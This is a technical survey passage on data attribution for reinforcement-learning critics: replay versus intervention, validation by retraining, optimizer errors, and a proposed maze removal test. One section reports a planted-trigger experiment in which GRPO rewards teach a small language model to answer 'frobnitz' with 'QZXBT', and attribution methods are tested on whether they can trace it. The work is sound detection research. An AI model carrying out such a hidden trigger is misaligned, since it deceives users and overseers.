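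RL-IF's backward pass, which scores all records at once, would also need to transpose the critic's coupling matrix $C$. Going backwards requires the transpose of each step's matrix, but the algorithm can use $H_j$ itself because the Hessian of the policy loss is symmetric. $C$ is not symmetric. In the chain, a backward pass from $s_1$ must move to $s_2$ and then to $s_3$, where the reward is. A program that failed to transpose $C$ would instead move to states that lead into $s_1$, of which there are none, and would report no influence from the later rewards. Automatic differentiation can compute the transposed product directly, so the change requires correct code more than extra computation.

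### What a fixed log can identify

RL-IF's sampling term estimates how later data would have changed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* examines when recorded data contain enough information for such an estimate. It distinguishes replay, which keeps the later data as recorded, from intervention, which keeps the history up to the record and lets the altered learner collect the later data again. In the doors example, the effect was 0 under replay and $-1$ under intervention.

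Let $c$ be one possible continuation of training and $F(\theta_c)$ the output at its end. For a small change in a record's weight,

$$\text{intervention} = \mathbb{E}[\text{replay}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(\theta_c),$$

where $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the continuation's probability changes. The second term disappears when later data do not depend on the learner, as in offline reinforcement learning. It is also zero if every continuation ends with the same output.

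This second term is why fixed logs are not enough in general. In the paper's thought experiment, an analyst knows the original probability of every continuation and how the learner would respond to each one at any weight of the record. Two environments can match on all of this and still react differently to an altered learner. For example, both might produce a certain observation half the time with the original parameters, while a small parameter change makes it more likely in one and less likely in the other.

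The effect of the intervention can be identified if the learner affects its data only through its actions. An ordinary simulator meets this condition, since the next state depends on the action and not on the network that chose it. Importance weights then give the result of the intervention from recorded continuations, as in off-policy evaluation, with the altered learner's policy as the evaluation policy and the original learner's policy as the behaviour policy. The condition would fail if, for example, a training schedule inspected the learner's parameters and used them in an unknown way to choose new tasks.

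The method also requires overlap, meaning that the original policy must sometimes take every action the altered policy would take. The greedy agent at the doors violates this requirement because it never goes left again after its first two visits, so the log has no continuation to reweight. An agent that sometimes opened a random door would satisfy it.

The paper also assumes that the analyst can compute the output from the learner's final state and the data distribution. A critic easily meets this condition because $V(s)$ is a function of the final parameters. The analyst must also know the update rule. Even then, identification here means only that the distribution of training runs determines the answer. A single log is one draw from that distribution, and importance weights can vary enormously over thousands of actions.

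The importance weight also shows how RL-IF approximates. An exact first-order correction for a later record would include all the actions since the deletion that led to it, but RL-IF uses only the action in the record itself.

Replay is more reliable when the learning rate is low. For a two-armed bandit, the paper proves that the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy keeps choosing both arms. The RL-IF results fit this pattern. The sampling term had no visible effect on the robots, which trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, but seemed to help in FrozenLake, where the rate was 0.005. The environments differ in many other ways, so the learning rate may not be the reason.

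The paper's account of its bandit example, in which replay and intervention have opposite signs, needs a correction. It describes a zero reward driving the learner away from the worse arm, but the printed update multiplies every change by the reward, so a zero reward would leave the policy unchanged. The sign reversal would have to come from a rewarded record.

A compromise between replay and full intervention lets the altered learner collect new data for $L$ rounds, then uses the original data distribution. This leaves out the alteration's effect on data from later rounds, but the resulting error is small if the disturbance fades or if the later data hardly respond to it. Scores from short windows therefore have a defined quantity to estimate, although bounding the error requires sensitivities that are hard to measure for a deep network.

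### Trajectory scores and routed ensembles

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) use attribution to choose training data for agents with conflicting objectives. They train a routed ensemble of several policies, assigning each trajectory to the policy with the highest estimated return for the current balance of objectives. The routing does not use attribution scores.

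Their separate attribution method samples subsets of trajectories or objectives and estimates how a policy trained on each subset would perform. Retraining on every subset would take too long, so the method approximates each result with policy gradients around one reference policy. It then fits a kernel regression that predicts performance from the subset used. Unlike a sum of individual scores, the regression can represent two trajectories or objectives that help only in combination.

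In the main comparison, the methods score whole tasks or objectives. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks, the kernel method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with measured effects, compared with 0.71 for influence functions and 0.45 for a version of TracIn adapted to online training. On an artificial problem built around interactions, the correlations were 0.91, 0.04 and 0.16, in the same order. Training a policy with the kernel method's three highest-scoring source tasks also gave higher average rewards than training with the other methods' selections, but on the robot benchmark the difference was smaller than the reported spread. All the scores concern a policy's performance, so the method ranks data by usefulness and does not trace a critic's value estimates to the rewards behind them.

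## Tests of whether attribution scores are right

The kernel method's correlations measure how closely its scores match the results of retraining. Researchers can also plant a known cause in the training data and check whether the scores identify it, compare the scores with those from simple baselines, or repeat the analysis with other random seeds. These checks come mostly from supervised learning. A method applied to a critic can pass some of them and still miss the rewards behind a value estimate.

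### Agreement with retraining

The library *dattri* (2024) includes the two usual retraining checks, leave-one-out correlation and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a critic, the retraining code must recompute the targets after each deletion of training data. If it reuses the original run's targets, frozen-target attribution can agree perfectly with retraining while missing every effect that passes from one state to another.

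Another check, which takes less compute, removes the highest-scoring examples and compares the result with removing random examples or those with scores near zero. It tests only the top of the ranking, but it is less sensitive to outliers than the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that a single badly scaled score can ruin an LDS, because the LDS adds up all the scores in a subset. Critics are prone to such outliers because their removal formula divides by $1-h_j$, which approaches zero when a transition is almost the only evidence of what follows a state.

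Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS, even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect for an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If the true correlation is $\rho$ and the test averages $R$ training runs per subset, the expected result is about

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

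where $\lambda$ is the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance of the true effects across subsets. They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for an image classifier and at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. On the image classifier, perfect scores would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Adding subsets does not fix this, but two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Noise is a less likely explanation for RL-IF's correlations of about 0.2, since with 32 runs per subset $\lambda$ would have to be about 96 to halve them.

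How well attribution scores agree with retraining can also depend on how much of training they cover. In *MathaMAGICal*, small language models learned arithmetic from scratch. MAGIC's scores for a full run of about 30,500 steps barely agreed with retraining (LDS of 0.17 and 0.22 on two seeds). On a larger model, scores for 100-step windows reached an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. But if a critic's weights are copied to its target network every 10,000 updates, most 100-step windows contain no copy, and tracing within them reduces to frozen-target attribution. The windows in which gradient tracing is most accurate may therefore be too short to test it on distant rewards.

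### Planted causes and simple baselines

Corrupting some rewards is a critic's equivalent of a test with mislabeled examples. But ranking records by their influence on their own predictions isn't enough. In the three-state chain, frozen-target attribution would find a corrupted exit reward when the output is $V(s_3)$ but not when it is $V(s_1)$. PIToD's accuracy checks have the same limitation. The corrupted reward should therefore be several steps away from the state whose value the researcher queries.

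Baselines matter because sorting records by TD error may find a corrupted reward without any attribution method, since such a reward usually causes a large TD error. In the original chain, sorting by TD-error size puts both exits first, which matches the true removal effects on $V(s_1)$ better than frozen-target attribution does. But this ranking is the same for every query, including states that the exits cannot affect. Testing several query states can therefore distinguish a useful attribution method from a general detector of unusual records.

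*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) combined a planted cause with baselines in BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for evaluating attribution in online reinforcement learning. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and estimates each response's advantage from its reward and the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

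The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". A short supervised warm-up on ten examples introduced the association. During the first 200 of 1,000 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses could receive a bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT". Attribution methods then had to find the responses that received the bonus.

In a closely matched earlier set-up, retraining without the rewarded responses lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds. Removing the same number of random responses changed nothing. This is evidence that the planted responses were a cause of the behaviour, although the bonus in that set-up applied throughout training. The main experiment did not retrain the model without the responses that the attribution methods selected.

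The table gives the main results. Each method selects as many responses as received the bonus, and precision is the share of those selected that had received it. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a response with the behaviour above a response from the same group without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision by training step, best targeted score | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
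| Precision by training step, gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision by training step, chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| AUC by response after fluency control, gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC by response after fluency control, gradient size alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Cosine of trigger-token gradient with target from real responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
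| Cosine of trigger-token gradient with artificial target | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted score on two of the three seeds. This worked because the planted bonus made rewards differ within groups, which produced larger gradients at the steps that contained it. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, GRPO's advantage estimates are zero and the group produces no update.

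Within the early training window, every method performed close to chance. The experiment stored one gradient per step, shared by all 16 responses in that step, so even a perfect method could not have done much better.

To compare individual responses, Nautiyal generated new ones from the step-100 checkpoint. Between 82 and 93 percent of them contained "QZXBT", and the model gave the rest low probability. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, predicted the behaviour at least as well as every gradient score from the same set of responses. After controlling for fluency, gradient direction and gradient size each did better than chance on two seeds, but not the same two. On a new set of responses from the same seed-1 checkpoint, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance.

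In the only signal that held on all three seeds, the gradient of the trigger tokens aligned with a target computed from "QZXBT" where it occurred in the model's own responses. It did not align with an artificial target that placed the word at the start of a reply. Even this result, like the comparison of new responses, shows that a gradient resembles the behaviour, but not which training responses caused it. The planted behaviour was also a single token, and one spread over a whole response could be harder to detect.

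GRPO has no learned critic and no bootstrapped targets, so these results are only a warning for work on critics. The size of a critic's gradients would not be linked to reward variation within groups in the same way. But a record's gradient is its TD error times $\nabla V(s_j)$, and its removal effect also contains the TD error, so gradient size could legitimately predict some removal effects. An attribution method has to do better than gradient size by identifying which states each record affects.

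### Changes in the distribution of outcomes

Repeating an analysis with new seeds often changes the scores. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates attribution values, and that more of this noise comes from the initial weights than from the order of the training data. In *MathaMAGICal*, rankings of single text blocks had almost no correlation between runs, although the same broad types of data stood out each time. A score that changes with the seed may still correctly describe one run, but it doesn't support a general claim about what the training algorithm learns from a record.

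Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models. A record's influence is how much the distribution of an output changes when the record is removed from the training data. One can measure this as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance. The LDS tests only the change in the mean, so they propose versions of the LDS that test the other two.

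Removing a link between states can change the spread of a critic's value estimates across training runs without changing their mean. Suppose the chain's two exits have rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, so all three values are 0 after training, whatever their initial values. The initial values are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$, training never updates $V(s_2)$, and $V(s_1)$ converges to 0.9 times the initial value of $s_2$. Over many runs, the standard deviation of $V(s_1)$ rises from 0 to 0.9 but its mean stays at 0, so a score based on the mean would give the missing step no influence.

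Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that when attribution scores agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining, the cause is often noise in the retraining. Suppose deleting a record lowers a value by 1 percent, while separate runs differ by a standard deviation of 5 percent. Reducing the standard error of the measured difference to half the effect takes about 200 runs with the record and 200 without it. If removing a group of records lowers the value by 10 percent, two runs of each kind are enough. Using the same initial weights and batch order for both kinds of run can reduce the number further, as long as the runs remain similar.

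### Errors from the optimizer and the length of training

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why unrolling can disagree with retraining even when retraining changes only one update. They removed an example from a single training step, kept everything else the same, and compared the change in loss with the unrolling estimate. The errors came from a formula that did not match the training procedure, the first-order approximation and, to a small extent, the computer's arithmetic.

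The largest mismatch came from the optimizer. Many attribution formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update by a running average of its squared gradients. Removing an example also changes that average, so the effect on the parameters is not proportional to the example's gradient. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and tested it on four models at three learning rates each. For GPT-2 at the lowest rate, the rank correlation between attribution scores and retraining results rose from 0.48 to 0.84. The largest relative gain was 500 percent, for an image classifier at a high learning rate, but the correlation there rose only from 0.015 to 0.090.

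The remaining error came mostly from the first-order approximation, which was worse at higher learning rates and when more training followed the removed update. On the same image classifier, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the corrected formula's correlation from 0.090 to 0.791. A derived estimate of the error for each example needs no retraining, and its rank correlation with the measured error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

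These experiments used classifiers and language models, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. In their terms, frozen-target attribution on a critic is another mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, and correcting only the optimizer would not fix it. Besides its coupling term, the critic recursion would need terms for AdamW's two running averages. The first-order error also accumulates for longer in long critic runs.

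### When only the final critic and the data survive

With only the final model, Wei and colleagues measure its sensitivity to record $i$ by further training from the final parameters $\theta$:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[f(\theta+\Delta\theta(D\setminus z_i,\xi)) - f(\theta+\Delta\theta(D,\xi))\big],$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the parameter change from further training and $\xi$ stands for its random choices. Subtracting the run on the full data removes the effect of the extra training itself, which matters because Bae and colleagues caution that further training can reflect the additional steps more than the missing record.

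Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 random seeds, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit. On small tabular datasets, products of gradients at the final parameters predicted the results well at first but less well as further training continued. Influence functions gave steadier predictions, but these were never as accurate as the best ones from gradient products. For image and text models, the predictions matched the results much less closely.

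For a critic, the amount of further training also determines which records can have an effect. Suppose someone has only the chain's trained values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and its four transitions. They delete the exit with reward 2 and run more sweeps. The first sweep lowers $V(s_3)$ to 0, the second lowers $V(s_2)$, and the third lowers $V(s_1)$. A test that stopped after two sweeps would find no influence on $V(s_1)$. If a fixed copy of the final critic supplied the targets, the test would find no influence on $V(s_1)$ however long training continued.

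Further training also requires the discount factor and the policy that chooses the next action, and the critic's parameters include neither. The test cannot measure the influence of a record that the replay buffer has already dropped. Even if the record is still in the buffer, deleting it may change nothing, as with the chain's missing link. The test measures whether the critic would keep its estimate, not where the estimate came from.

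### A removal test for a bootstrapped critic

A direct test could use a small maze with two corridors, each leading to its own reward. A fixed policy collects the data, and a neural critic with a target network learns to estimate that policy's values. Because the policy and dataset are fixed, the distinction that *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* draws between replay and new data collection doesn't arise. The maze is small enough to store the values in a table, so researchers can check the test code against the exact removal formula before training a neural critic. This design and the run counts that follow are a proposal.

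The program removes whole episodes, about 5 percent at a time. Standard LDS tests often remove half of the training data, which could cut a corridor off from its reward. The researchers should choose the subsets before computing any scores. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for single examples, with 50 removals and one full run for each of 50 seeds, or 2,550 training runs in total.

One hundred subsets with two training runs each would be a reasonable start. Vary and colleagues show that, with their noise correction, adding subsets keeps improving accuracy even at two runs per subset. They also correct a bias in rank correlations computed from few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets matched the accuracy of 96 on an image classifier. A pilot should estimate $\lambda$ first, because their implementation can still understate the correlation when $\lambda/R$ exceeds 3. With two runs per subset, a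 $\lambda$ above 6 would mean using more runs or larger groups of episodes.

Measuring changes in spread takes more seeds. Ten chosen removals with 50 seeds each, plus 50 runs on the full data, would take 550 runs and estimate each standard deviation to within about 10 percent. The removed episodes should include some that supply rare links between states.

The test should compare each attribution method with these baselines:

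- the size of each record's TD error, averaged over its uses in training
- the size of its gradient, averaged in the same way
- random scores
- the same attribution method with frozen targets.

The size baselines have no sign, so they can predict only the size of a change. The TD error with its sign reversed is a fairer baseline for the LDS, because deleting a record with a positive TD error usually lowers values.

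The tested outputs should include the critic's values one step from a reward, 20 steps from it, and in the other corridor. The difference between the two actions' values at the junction shows whether removing data would change the agent's choice, and the average value over starting states shows the effect on the policy's estimated value. The TD loss is a poor output to test because removing data changes the targets as well as the critic's predictions. Researchers should also compare the predicted and measured sizes of the changes, because a rank correlation ignores size.

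Another 200 runs would repeat the 100 subset removals, using targets computed by the target networks saved from a full-data run. The difference between a removal's effect in these runs and its effect in ordinary retraining is the part that passes through the bootstrapped targets. If a method's scores agree with the fixed-target runs but not with ordinary retraining, the method is missing that part. The whole test would take 950 runs, or about 158 hours on one machine at ten minutes per run.
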